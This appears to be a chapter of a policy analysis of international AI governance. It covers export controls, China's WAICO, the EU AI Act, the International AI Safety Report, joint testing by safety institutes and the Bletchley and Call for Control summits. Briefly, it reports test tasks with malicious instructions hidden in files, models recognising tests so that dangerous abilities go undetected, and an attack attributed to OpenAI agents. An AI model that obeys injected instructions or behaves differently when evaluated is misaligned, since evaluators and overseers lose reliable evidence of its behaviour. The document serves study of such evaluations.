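Washington can limit access to the computing power needed for frontier models, as its export controls have shown, but Chesterman adds that its ability to do so depends on who is in office. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended export controls to the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of certain advanced closed models. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it, while keeping controls on advanced chips. A government deciding whether to join an American-led agreement has to consider whether a threat to withhold technology, or a promise to share it, will outlast the next election.

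Restricting chip exports can also weaken the power that comes from controlling chips. Nvidia reported that it was effectively shut out of the Chinese market for data-centre computing by the end of its 2026 financial year, and that this had helped competitors gain customers and developers, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). Nvidia has a commercial interest in saying so, but Treasury Secretary Bessent has also remarked on how few orders China places for Nvidia's H200, which the United States allows it to buy under licence, as Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports. He attributed this to China's efforts to develop its own chips. In any case, these controls aim to use structural power to hold back a rival, which doesn't make the rival a follower.

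### What can the two strongest powers agree on?

Two large powers could, in principle, manage without followers. If each one's membership is worth 4 to everyone, each gets 8 − 5 = 3. Either would gain 1 by leaving while the other stayed, but would lose 3 if its departure made the other leave too. An agreement between them could therefore hold as long as each monitors the other.

After President Xi visited the United States in September 2026, the White House announced a US-China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Bessent says he also expects them to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release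 (Sputnik, 2026, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*).

Little of this was in place two months later. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due and said neither side had explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo argues that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other.

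Later in November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA pointed out that neither government put this in a written statement. In the same week as Bessent's remarks, the United States tightened its scrutiny of processor exports to several countries and restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips.

The model describes this relationship badly because, in it, neither side minds if the other gains more. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, told a panel that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Each will therefore distrust any rule that slows it down more than the other. An incident channel avoids most of that problem because it is cheap, useful to both and doesn't affect who wins. It is a bargain between two rivals, and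 it would become joint leadership only if other countries accepted the reporting threshold or test methods the two worked out.

### China's organisation

China has tried to attract followers with a new institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it proposed in July 2025 (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. The signatories included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia. Arab48 counted ten African and twelve Asian countries among them.

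By 12 August, China's foreign minister was putting the number of founding states of the World AI Cooperation Organisation at 38. Anna Sytnik, a member of the BRICS–Russia expert council, notes in her Kommersant column *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026) that none belongs to the G7 or the European Union. Many had not yet ratified the founding agreement when she wrote. La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* reports that China said in November it had been the first to do so. Russia accepted the agreement the same month. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives 26 November as the effective date of both the agreement and the Russian decree accepting it, so it is unclear whether the organisation legally exists yet or Russia has only completed its own acceptance.

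China's material offer is modest so far. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). That is about 35 places a year for each of WAICO's 29 founding states, even if no other country gets any. Because the offer is to developing countries in general, a government apparently doesn't have to join WAICO to benefit. China also offers open models, which the Atlantic Council says are central to its pitch outside the West. These may win goodwill, but China can hardly threaten to withhold them, since anyone can download them.

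Joining also requires little. Members pay annual contributions, and Sytnik's account of the agreement mentions no duty to test anything. But its members' lack of alternatives may better explain WAICO's appeal. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the G7 members belonged to all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, while about a hundred states belonged to none. WAICO offers states in the second group a seat and a vote.

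Voting could restrain China, since each member has one vote and the council decides by a two-thirds majority when it can't reach consensus. Sytnik doubts that equal votes mean equal influence, because the headquarters are in Shanghai, there is no standing body of independent scientific experts, and no rule limits how much of the budget one donor can supply. Whoever pays for the staff may have considerable influence over what reaches the council. The founders have accepted China as a host, but it will be clearer whether they accept its ideas about safety when the council votes on a rule that would disadvantage them.

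### Access to the European market

The European Union has less to offer in chips and frontier models, but developers want its customers. The AI Act applies the penalty from the model to companies. A developer that refuses to meet the rules risks fines and, eventually, the loss of its European sales. If those sales are worth more than the cost of compliance, it has a reason to comply.

Such a rule's effect on the rest of the world depends on whether companies can confine it to Europe. A company can show a notice only to users in Europe. A safety test is harder to confine, because a developer that has tested a model for the European market has the results for every other market too. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this spread the "Brussels effect". Testing before release looks like a good candidate, although this is an inference. Frontier developers also test for their own reasons, so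 it is difficult to tell which tests they run because of European law.

By Eckersley's definition, a developer that tests only to keep its customers isn't a follower, but it might become one later. Once it has paid for the tests, it has an interest in making competitors elsewhere pay for them too, so it may start to argue for the European rule in other countries.

The threat also hurts the EU, because European businesses go without a model if its developer launches late in Europe or not at all. The EU has to be willing to accept that, and its recent behaviour suggests that its willingness has limits. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that the EU had postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. These duties concern uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, so the postponement does not change Article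 55, which covers the most capable general-purpose models. The EU also had a practical reason to postpone, since the technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready. Still, a developer that has seen one set of deadlines move may spend less on preparing for the next.

### Do rival leaders split their followers?

Rival coalitions do little harm if their rules are compatible. Suppose there are two leaders, each worth 4 to everyone, and eight ordinary followers, each worth 1. If every government's testing benefits all the others, a member gets 4 + 4 + 8 − 5 = 11, whether there is one agreement or two. But if two coalitions use incompatible tests, each government's testing may benefit only its own coalition. A member of a coalition with one leader and four followers then gets only 4 + 4 − 5 = 3. Because members still gain, neither coalition has to collapse, and a wasteful split could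 last a long time.

Some governments are trying to avoid choosing between the American and Chinese coalitions. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, in June 2026 and then became a founder of WAICO. Singapore takes part in Pax Silica and is considering an invitation from WAICO, while Bangladesh has settled for observer status. WAICO allows its members to belong to both. Sytnik writes that Washington has drafted a warning that states which also join the Chinese system could lose their place in the American one. Her claim needs confirmation from a source further from the BRICS governments, and she describes only a draft. If the United States carried out the warning, it would penalise states for joining another coalition without making its own more attractive.

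Fang and Zhang expect the contest between the United States and China to depend mainly on which of them can attract and keep followers. Small states can benefit from this competition because it gives each power a reason to improve its offer. The danger is that the powers improve their offers by demanding less. Floridi, in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, argues that when institutions overlap and none ranks above the others, states and companies can choose the forum and norms that suit them. He thinks the most powerful of them benefit from this, so they have the least reason to bring the forums together.

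The overlap has the advantages Kerry and colleagues describe while nobody knows which test works best, but it becomes a problem once a developer can use its signature on a weak text as an excuse for ignoring a stronger one. The four companies that signed in Washington but not in Paris may have been shopping in Floridi's sense, or they may equally have felt unable to refuse their own president. Neither text is strict enough for their choice to reveal much about their motives.

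Floridi suggests some signs that a voluntary text might lead to something binding, including a review clause, a timetable for legislation, named responsibilities and monitoring. He finds that the Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi texts mostly lack them. The White House Accord comes slightly closer, because it assigns tasks to particular people within each company and the signatories have since promised a review of compliance. But each company's own board will carry out that review, and the Accord's line about future laws has no date.

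### When strength fails to fix the rules

Governments also don't own most of what makes them strong in AI. Chesterman stresses that companies decide what to build, how fast, with which safeguards and when to release it. Even the public safety institutes depend on those companies for access to models, and a president who promises an ally access to a frontier model is promising something a company owns.

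Even states that control resources directly have often failed to use that control to set the rules. Morton's main example is the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Arvid Pardo, the delegate of newly independent Malta, championed the idea that the deep seabed was the "common heritage of mankind". The General Assembly adopted the idea in 1970, and it later went into the convention. The United States and other industrial countries opposed plans to make mining companies transfer technology and share profits with developing countries. The convention still went ahead in 1982, and the United States never joined.

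The defeat for structural power that Morton sees here was only partial. Shortly before the convention entered into force in 1994, governments agreed to give industrialised states more representation and higher production quotas on the seabed. The strong states could not set the original rule but later got much of it rewritten, probably because seabed mining needed their companies and money. An AI agreement that required real testing of frontier models would also need American companies, so an American refusal to join would matter more than the refusal in Paris did.

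Talks on foreign investment failed more clearly. In 1995 the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, set out to agree on rules protecting investors within two years and then open the agreement to other countries. Together they held much of the world's capital. But France wanted to exempt its cultural industries, the European Union wanted preferential treatment for its own members, and campaigners objected to letting investors take governments to international arbitration. France withdrew in October 1998 and the talks collapsed. An assistant to the chair said afterwards that the negotiators had not expected to have to sell the agreement politically. Morton chose these cases as illustrations, so they can't show how often strong states fail, but they do show that even a small group of rich, similar countries can fail. That is a problem for plans to settle AI rules among a few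 like-minded powers first.

Investors got much of their protection anyway through bilateral investment treaties, which rose in number from 1,857 in 1999 to 2,363 almost two decades later. A country that had resisted a general rule might accept a similar one from a single partner whose money it wanted. The United States has begun to make bilateral AI agreements as well, with India and Japan among others. Such deals favor the stronger state because the weaker one negotiates alone, but they work less well for safety because a dangerous model can do harm far beyond the countries that have signed.

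## How does technical knowledge turn into leadership?

A government with no AI chips to withhold can still lead a coalition if the other members adopt its way of describing and measuring a danger. This usually takes four steps. First, someone names the problem, so that people with scattered worries start discussing the same thing. Second, someone supplies a measure that separates serious cases from trivial ones. Third, researchers use the measure to produce findings that other governments accept, including some that would have preferred a different answer. Fourth, negotiators write the measure into a text. Until this last step, the research may educate many officials, but it doesn't change what the coalition demands.

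Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is a technical measure that governments have written into official rules. Governments wanted to identify potentially dangerous models early, and researchers had found that a model's abilities tend to rise with its training compute. Compute is also fairly easy to check, because it depends on physical chips from a few suppliers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites two compute thresholds, 10²⁵ calculations in the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ in an executive order of the Biden administration. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, above the European threshold and below the American one.

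The use of compute as a measure has spread without agreement on a threshold. The proposals for international agreements that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a ten-thousandfold range. Some researchers distrust compute altogether because its link with ability is an observed pattern, not a law. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh define frontier AI by what it can do and set no compute threshold. Supplying a measure evidently gives someone influence over what negotiators argue about, but perhaps much less over what they decide.

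### Epistemic communities

The usual theory of how experts influence international agreements comes from the political scientist Peter Haas. *Introduction* (Haas, 1992), which opens a journal issue on knowledge and power, defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging whether a claim is valid, and a policy project.

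Such a community of experts gains influence when ministers are uncertain. A minister who doesn't understand how a danger arises can't easily say what her country's interest is, so an expert who explains the causes may also change her view of that interest. If the experts then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, their influence can outlast the original worry. Haas adds that officials often don't ask for help until there is a crisis.

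Contributors to the journal issue disagreed about why politicians take advice. Some assumed that politicians seek information and defer to whoever can give credible advice, while others assumed that they defer only to advice that serves aims they already have. If the second group is right, governments will cite a safety report mainly when it supports their existing policy, so the report will look more influential than it is.

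Haas acknowledged limits to the theory. He accepted that the distribution of power between states strongly limits how far governments act on experts' preferences, and noted that studies of American policy had found that scientists had only slight and short-lived influence. When the evidence is ambiguous and experts disagree, politicians tend to decide on political grounds.

AI safety researchers only partly fit the definition. They share the practice of testing models for dangerous abilities, and presumably most of them think developers should find such abilities before release. They agree less about causes, since experts differ on how likely or how near a loss of human control is. They are furthest from shared standards of validity. According to Scholefield and colleagues, nobody yet knows how to design tests that are valid, reliable and comprehensive, and rewording a prompt can significantly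 change a model's score. The researchers look like a community that is still forming, and the institutes' joint work on test methods is an attempt to develop those standards.

*Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) criticizes most research on the subject for focusing too narrowly on groups of scientists. That focus would be a particular mistake with AI, where company staff and officials who run tests hold much of the expertise.

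### The International AI Safety Report

World leaders at Bletchley asked for a shared evidence base on advanced AI. Britain, the summit's host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio to produce it, according to the UK government (2025). The first full edition of the report appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. For the second, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 100 experts, including a panel of advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The listed nominators include China but not the United States, although Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed the text.

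Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), written for the first report, the chair and the secretariat try to bring the panel to a consensus, and the chair decides if they fail. Panel members who still disagree with the near-final version may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The rules don't require consensus, though the interim report may have been written that way. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) described it as "apparently developed by consensus".

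The UK government said that the practice of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had helped to inspire these principles. But governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, so a single delegation can hold up a sentence, though once a summary is out a government can hardly claim that it never agreed. An adviser on the AI panel can't block anything. This protects the text from dilution and makes it quicker to write, but it leaves every government free to ignore it. Bengio and colleagues state that the Report doesn't necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. Its influence on national policy depends more on persuasion. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice, panel members are to share and promote the findings in their own countries.

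The Report makes no policy recommendations, which seems at odds with Haas's fourth condition, a shared policy project. Bengio handles this by separating his roles. According to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he spoke as a researcher, not as chair, when he argued that an international agreement was in countries' rational interest. A sceptical government might find the separation unconvincing because his organisation, LawZero, backs the Paris text, but it lets officials who dislike Bengio's politics use the Report's evidence.

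Britain has kept much of the organising work. It promised to supply the secretariat until participating countries agree on a long-term home for it, and in 2026 most of the staff still worked at the UK AI Security Institute, with the rest at Mila, a research institute in Quebec. The secretariat can't decide the content, but under the 2024 rules it advises the chair on whom to recruit, collates the panel's comments and coordinates the edits. Britain's position therefore depends on strategic leadership as much as on knowledge.

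Governments also choose what to take from the document. In the forewords to the 2026 edition, the British minister stresses trust, adoption and prosperity, while his Indian counterpart stresses inclusion and fair access to computing power. Chatham House had warned that policymakers can co-opt or reframe independent expertise. The forewords are a mild example of this, but a report that both ministers can use is also more likely to be read in both governments.

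The Report also has competition from the UN's scientific panel, which now publishes its own findings, starting with the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the Report's 2026 edition to risks at the frontier, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly so that the two reports would complement each other.

### Testing together

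The institutes' international network, whose members have since dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name, has concentrated on the tests themselves. Its second joint exercise, in February 2025, tested whether language models' safeguards also hold in languages other than English. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* lists ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu, and five categories of harm. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea as other participants. Such exercises give countries without a frontier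 developer something to contribute, because a large American company may have few people who can judge a model's answers in Kiswahili.

The third exercise, which the network announced in July 2025, tested AI agents, which are systems that plan and use tools to carry out tasks. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led another on cybersecurity. Other members' accounts differ slightly. The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) also lists Japan as a leader. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) says the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. These accounts may all be true, since leading an exercise and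 running the tests are different jobs.

In the fraud and leakage strand, the participants gave agents 158 tasks, adding up the counts for each source. Most came from public collections, and Kenya wrote ten. Translators and native speakers put the English tasks into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The agents ran on two models, a larger closed one and a smaller one with open weights. Two other models and human annotators judged the results.

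Seah and colleagues explain that the purpose was to learn about methods, more than to find out how safe the models were. Much of what they describe consists of choices that could change a score without any change in the model:

- **What counts as safe.** Some tasks were harmless but hid a malicious instruction in a file. An agent failed if it obeyed the instruction, and it also failed if it refused the harmless task. A tester who treated every refusal as safe would publish a higher pass rate for the same behaviour.
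- **What goes into the total.** The pass rate divides the number of passes by all the tasks, so a task that breaks down for technical reasons pulls the score down even though it reveals nothing about safety.
- **How the tools work.** Some earlier test sets used a language model to imitate the agent's tools, and the imitation could vary between runs. The participants wrote those tools by hand to keep the comparison between languages fair. They also had to agree on which parts of the code to translate.
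- **Who judges.** The developer of one of the two judging models claimed support for English only, yet the exercise covered nine languages.

The participants measured the last problem with a discrepancy rate, the share of tasks on which the human and the judging model disagree about pass or fail, excluding tasks the human could not assess. If annotators can assess 150 tasks and the model's verdict differs from theirs on 15, the rate is 10%. The rate can hide disagreement. If a human thinks an agent carried out part of a harmful task and the judging model classifies the task as fully carried out, both record a failure and the rate doesn't change.

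Singapore ran the tests in this strand on a tool called Moonshot, sent the other participants annotation guides and led the analysis. This is a fairly pure form of knowledge-based leadership, because whoever writes the annotation guide largely decides what counts as a pass. The others followed by working on those terms, though France and South Korea also ran variations of their own. A much harder test of leadership is whether any of them has since used Singapore's definitions in its own rules.

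### The British institute's authority

Britain has no general AI law that its AI Security Institute could use to get a developer's cooperation or another government's attention, so the Institute has to produce work that others want. It leads the cybersecurity strand and hosts the Report's secretariat, which has put it at the centre of two international projects despite its having little legal power.

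In 2024 the institute also acknowledged that evaluations cannot currently "act as a 'certification' function" (quoted in Scholefield and colleagues). Admitting this probably makes its findings more believable, but it also limits how negotiators can use them. A clause banning the release of any model without a safety certificate would require a judgement that the institute says no one can yet make.

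Researchers disagree about what an evaluation should prove. Luca Righetti, as reported by Scholefield and colleagues, argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions well but give little help to a novice trying to cause harm. He recommends that researchers first decide what evidence would persuade policymakers to act, such as a controlled trial with non-experts, and then design the test to produce it. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would put the burden on developers to show that their models are safe.

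The first half of Righetti's argument has become weaker. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which could let dangerous abilities go undetected. A low score is less reassuring if the model might have behaved differently outside the test. This strengthens the case for Miotti and Wasil's approach, but developers face the same problem when they try to prove safety. Shifting the burden of proof to developers would change the institute's job from finding evidence to judging a developer's case, and its refusal would have little effect without a law to enforce it.

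### Has a measure reached a coalition's text?

If these bodies lead through knowledge, at least one of their terms or measures should appear in a text that a coalition has signed. Four candidates look plausible.

| Term or measure | Earlier source | Later text | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Frontier" as the place to look for risk | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Explicit, but the scientists borrowed from the governments |
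| "General-purpose AI" as the subject | International AI Safety Report, 2025 | Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Explicit, but between groups of experts |
| Dangerous capabilities as a trigger for action | Developers' policies, then the 2026 Report | Call for Control, 2026 | A similar idea with several possible origins |
| Comparable methods of testing | The network's joint exercises | Paris Declaration, 2026 | The signatories gave the network the task but adopted no particular test |

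The clearest borrowing is in *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities that grew out of an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It says that it follows the International AI Safety Report in covering only general-purpose AI. It also credits the report for the "defence-in-depth" model, which groups research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and monitoring and intervening after release. These acknowledgements satisfy Torney's requirement that a follower refer to the earlier adoption.

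But the Consensus isn't a coalition text. Its contributors took part as individuals, even those who worked for governments, OpenAI or Anthropic, and they excluded policy research from the document. Several of them had also worked on the Report, including Bengio, who chaired it and sat on the committee that drafted the Consensus, and two of the Consensus's writing coordinators. Because of this overlap, the Consensus citing the Report doesn't show that the Report persuaded anyone new. The Bletchley Declaration had also used the term before the Report did.

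The Call for Control is more interesting because heads of government signed it. Its text refers to capability thresholds, and the Indian minister's foreword singles out dangerous capability thresholds as one of the approaches the Report highlights. The two documents are seven months apart, which is consistent with the Report having influenced the Call. However, Anthropic and OpenAI had already written dangerous capabilities into their risk policies in 2023, and the UN panel issued its brief on loss of control as the Call was launched. Any of these could have been the source of the Call's reference to thresholds, or its drafters might have thought of the idea themselves.

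The signatories of the Paris declaration recognized the network by giving it a task, but the declaration includes no measure from the joint exercises, such as the pass rate or the discrepancy rate. This suggests that the three bodies have influenced what coalitions want measured but have not yet persuaded them to accept a particular measurement.

### Who holds the evidence?

An institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer gives it access. Belfield expects that independent testing will require structured access, meaning a controlled way to examine a model, and perhaps access to the weights. Developers also have records of how people use their models and of earlier versions that were never released. If they choose what outsiders see, the knowledge that seems to give an institute its authority depends partly on their cooperation.

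Bengio and colleagues record in the Report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards, because testing before deployment could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons. They also cite AI companies' security analyses as evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks. Outsiders would have struggled to establish either of these important findings without the companies. Nothing suggests that the companies misreported them, but if a company had stayed silent, Bengio and colleagues might not have noticed the gap.

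Developers have reasons to share some of what they know. Song and colleagues compare them with Boeing and Airbus, which compete on aircraft but cooperate on safety information, and suggest that risk thresholds and evaluation methods could be areas of mutual interest. The comparison works best for knowledge that gives nobody a competitive advantage, since a developer has less reason to share a finding that would delay its launch.

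Governments can also obtain access through their power over developers. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that in 2026 OpenAI limited the first preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the request of the US government, which wanted time to assess the model's capabilities. American officials had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict two models over national security concerns. British officials would find it harder to do either. Structural power can thus produce the knowledge that knowledge-based leadership depends on. The two kinds of leadership may be harder to separate in AI than in climate negotiations, where scientists could measure the atmosphere without oil companies' cooperation.

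Incidents reduce this dependence because they produce evidence outside the developer's control. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an attack before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. A victim's records can show what a system did when nobody was testing it, which avoids the problem of models that recognise tests. But such records are a poor substitute for access, because they become available only after the harm and cover only detected attacks, and explaining why the agents acted as they did usually requires records that only the developer has.

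Open-weight models help more with routine work because anyone can download them. An institute can repeat a test, change its wording or let another country check the result without asking permission. The network's third exercise included one such model. Findings about an open model may not apply to a more capable closed one, but lessons about translation, scoring and unreliable judges should carry over to some extent. Once an institute has worked out its methods on open models, it can ask a developer for more specific access, and other governments can more easily tell whether a refusal is reasonable.

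## How do convenors lead by setting agendas and brokering agreement?

A convenor without chips or a test method of its own can still influence an agreement. It decides who comes, what they discuss, when they meet and usually whose draft they start from. If the participants confide in it, it also learns what each of them would really accept. This is strategic leadership, and the most developed theory of it concerns the chairs of formal international negotiations.

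### Why negotiators give a chair power

Governments let one person or state run the meeting even though they guard their right to decide. In *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, the political scientist Jonas Tallberg (2006) argues that they do this because talks without a chair tend to fail in three ways.

An agenda can fail because it is overcrowded or half-formed, or because it never settles. Suppose three governments can agree on only one next step, which could be a testing rule, an incident hotline or a fund to train testers. The first government ranks them rule, hotline, fund; the second ranks them hotline, fund, rule; and the third ranks them fund, rule, hotline. Two of the three prefer the rule to the hotline, two prefer the hotline to the fund, and two prefer the fund to the rule. Every option loses to another, so the talks could continue without settling on one. A chair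 can end this by holding a vote between two options, then a vote between the winner and the third. But if everyone votes honestly, the option the chair saves for the second vote always wins.

Bargaining can also fail because each side hides how far it would go. Two governments might be negotiating over how many days outside evaluators should get with a model before its release. One publicly demands 60 but would settle for 20. The other publicly offers 10 but would tolerate 40. They could agree on anything from 20 to 40 days, but they may fail to reach a deal because neither can see this overlap. A chair who has spoken to both in private can see it and propose 30 days in a single text.

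Finally, a group has to deal with outsiders, such as states that haven't joined or companies it wants something from. Someone must speak for the group, and the chair usually does.

Tallberg traces chairs' power to information and control over procedure. Chairs know what the parties will accept. With a secretariat's help, they often know the subject and the rules better than the parties do. They also have a better idea than the parties of how much influence a chair has on the result. Chairs decide the order and frequency of sessions and whether to work from rival proposals or one text. During sessions, they decide who speaks and sum up what the parties have agreed.

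### How a chair can use the position for itself

In the evaluator example, 22 days and 38 days would both produce an agreement. A chair whose own companies dislike testing can propose 22, and the other government may accept without learning that it could have had more days. In Tallberg's theory, the chair first helps the parties reach an agreement that leaves no shared gain unused. It then steers them towards the version closest to its own preference, as in this example.

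How much a chair can steer an agreement depends on the decision rules. If every party must consent, the chair has little room because it has to satisfy all of them. Majority voting gives it more room because it can leave out a party with extreme demands. How the chair is chosen also matters. States that take turns as chair tend to allow one another some latitude, since each will have its own chance. When states elect a chair from among themselves, they look for one with moderate or weak preferences, or appoint two chairs who will watch each other.

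This is a less flattering picture of strategic leadership than Eckersley's, in which a leader pursues a purpose that the others regard as their own. The two are compatible as long as the chair's private gain doesn't deprive the others of the agreement. In an earlier paper, *The Power of the Chair in International Bargaining*, Tallberg (2002) notes that scholars used to think mediators had to be impartial, but most now accept that a mediator with a stake in the result may be the most effective kind.

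Tallberg also describes a rival account from sociology, in which chairs try to meet an expectation of fairness and gain influence because others see the office as legitimate. On this account, a chair caught favouring itself loses the trust it depends on. To decide between the accounts, a researcher would need to know whether parties changed their positions because the chair controlled the draft or because they trusted the chair. Nobody has published that kind of evidence on AI summits.

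The theory fits AI coalitions imperfectly. In Tallberg's theory, the negotiating states give the chair its powers, but Britain, Finland and Norway appointed themselves. A self-appointed convenor can also choose the guests, unlike the chair of a standing organisation. Most AI declarations need neither unanimity nor a majority, because whoever likes the text signs it and the rest don't. The convenor must therefore choose between a text that particular states will accept and a stronger text that they may refuse. Britain in 2023 and the two Nordic governments in 2026 made roughly opposite choices.

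### Bletchley: one text for Washington and Beijing

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, wanted both the United States and China to attend the UK's AI Safety Summit. He argued that a serious safety strategy had to start by engaging all the AI powers, according to Hirdaramani in *The UK's AI Safety Summit takes cutting-edge AI as seriously as the climate crisis*. GZERO Media (2023) lists Vice President Kamala Harris and China's vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, among the guests, along with the UN secretary-general, the president of the European Commission, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. That guest list gave governments worried about looking isolated or uninformed a reason to attend.

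Britain had made the United States and China indispensable, so it needed a subject on which they could agree. The Bletchley Declaration asked the 28 countries and the European Union to cooperate in identifying the risks of frontier AI and to adopt policies suited to those risks, but it let each government decide what that required.

The more demanding commitment was made separately from the declaration. Virgin Radio Dubai reported that leading developers agreed at the summit to work with governments on testing new frontier models before release. Separating the two was good brokerage, because the declaration no longer depended on whether China, or anyone else, would accept the testing plan. It also meant that signing the declaration was not evidence of support for the plan.

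Attention to the harm AI was already doing also suffered, as did representation of the rest of the world. In a speech at the American embassy in London, Harris called for action on discrimination and threats to democratic norms as well as on "existential" dangers, Courthouse News reported. A host controls its own agenda but can't stop an important guest from promoting another one nearby. A comment published by the University of Cambridge defended China's invitation on the grounds that AI would probably advance quickly there and that Chinese rules on generative AI were among the most robust anywhere. It also criticised the absence of most countries, and warned against a club of wealthy countries "doing AI" while everyone else "has AI done to them". Inviting more governments would have addressed that criticism but would probably have made the text harder to agree on.

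Britain benefited from convening the summit, as Tallberg would expect. According to GZERO Media, Sunak was trying to put his country at the forefront of AI regulation, and Britain still supplies most of the secretariat of the scientific report that the summit requested. This doesn't seem to have disadvantaged the other participants much. The report and the institutes' network may matter more than the declaration, because they gave officials work to do after the summit.

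Britain met two parts of the three-part test of leadership. It had the trust, or at least the attention, of both the United States and China, and it used this to promote a common text. It is less clear that Britain changed anyone's mind, since both powers may have wanted a modest joint statement anyway and needed only an occasion for one. Without seeing the drafts, we can say at most that Britain made it easy to agree.

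Hosting alone doesn't guarantee that much. France had the same advantages at the Paris summit of February 2025, but neither the United States nor Britain signed the declaration. According to Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration*, Vice President Vance used the summit to attack Europe's Digital Services Act and to warn against partnering with "authoritarian" regimes. Keir Starmer, by then Britain's prime minister, didn't attend. It would be unfair to blame French diplomacy for all of this, since a new US administration had taken office only three weeks earlier.

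### The Call for Control: a firmer text without the great powers

Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, and Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, launched their Call on Monday 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the annual UN debate. Five days earlier, António Guterres had named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The UN's scientific panel published its brief on the day of the launch, and Presidents Trump and Xi were due to discuss AI when they met that week. Guterres welcomed the Call within hours. The date was well chosen, because an identical text released in August would have had fewer leaders nearby to sign it and less chance of entering their speeches.

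The Call makes a demand of each of three groups:

1. **Companies** should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. **Governments and regional organisations** should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region can obtain expertise and trusted evaluation.
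3. **UN member states** should build on existing bodies and explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The second demand explains some of the Call's appeal beyond the European Union. A government in Nairobi or Chișinău has little to gain from a testing rule it can't check, but may gain a good deal from a promise of help with checking. The preamble also says that stronger oversight must not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. The Call thus packages something for each kind of signatory into one document, although it isn't public who asked for which part.

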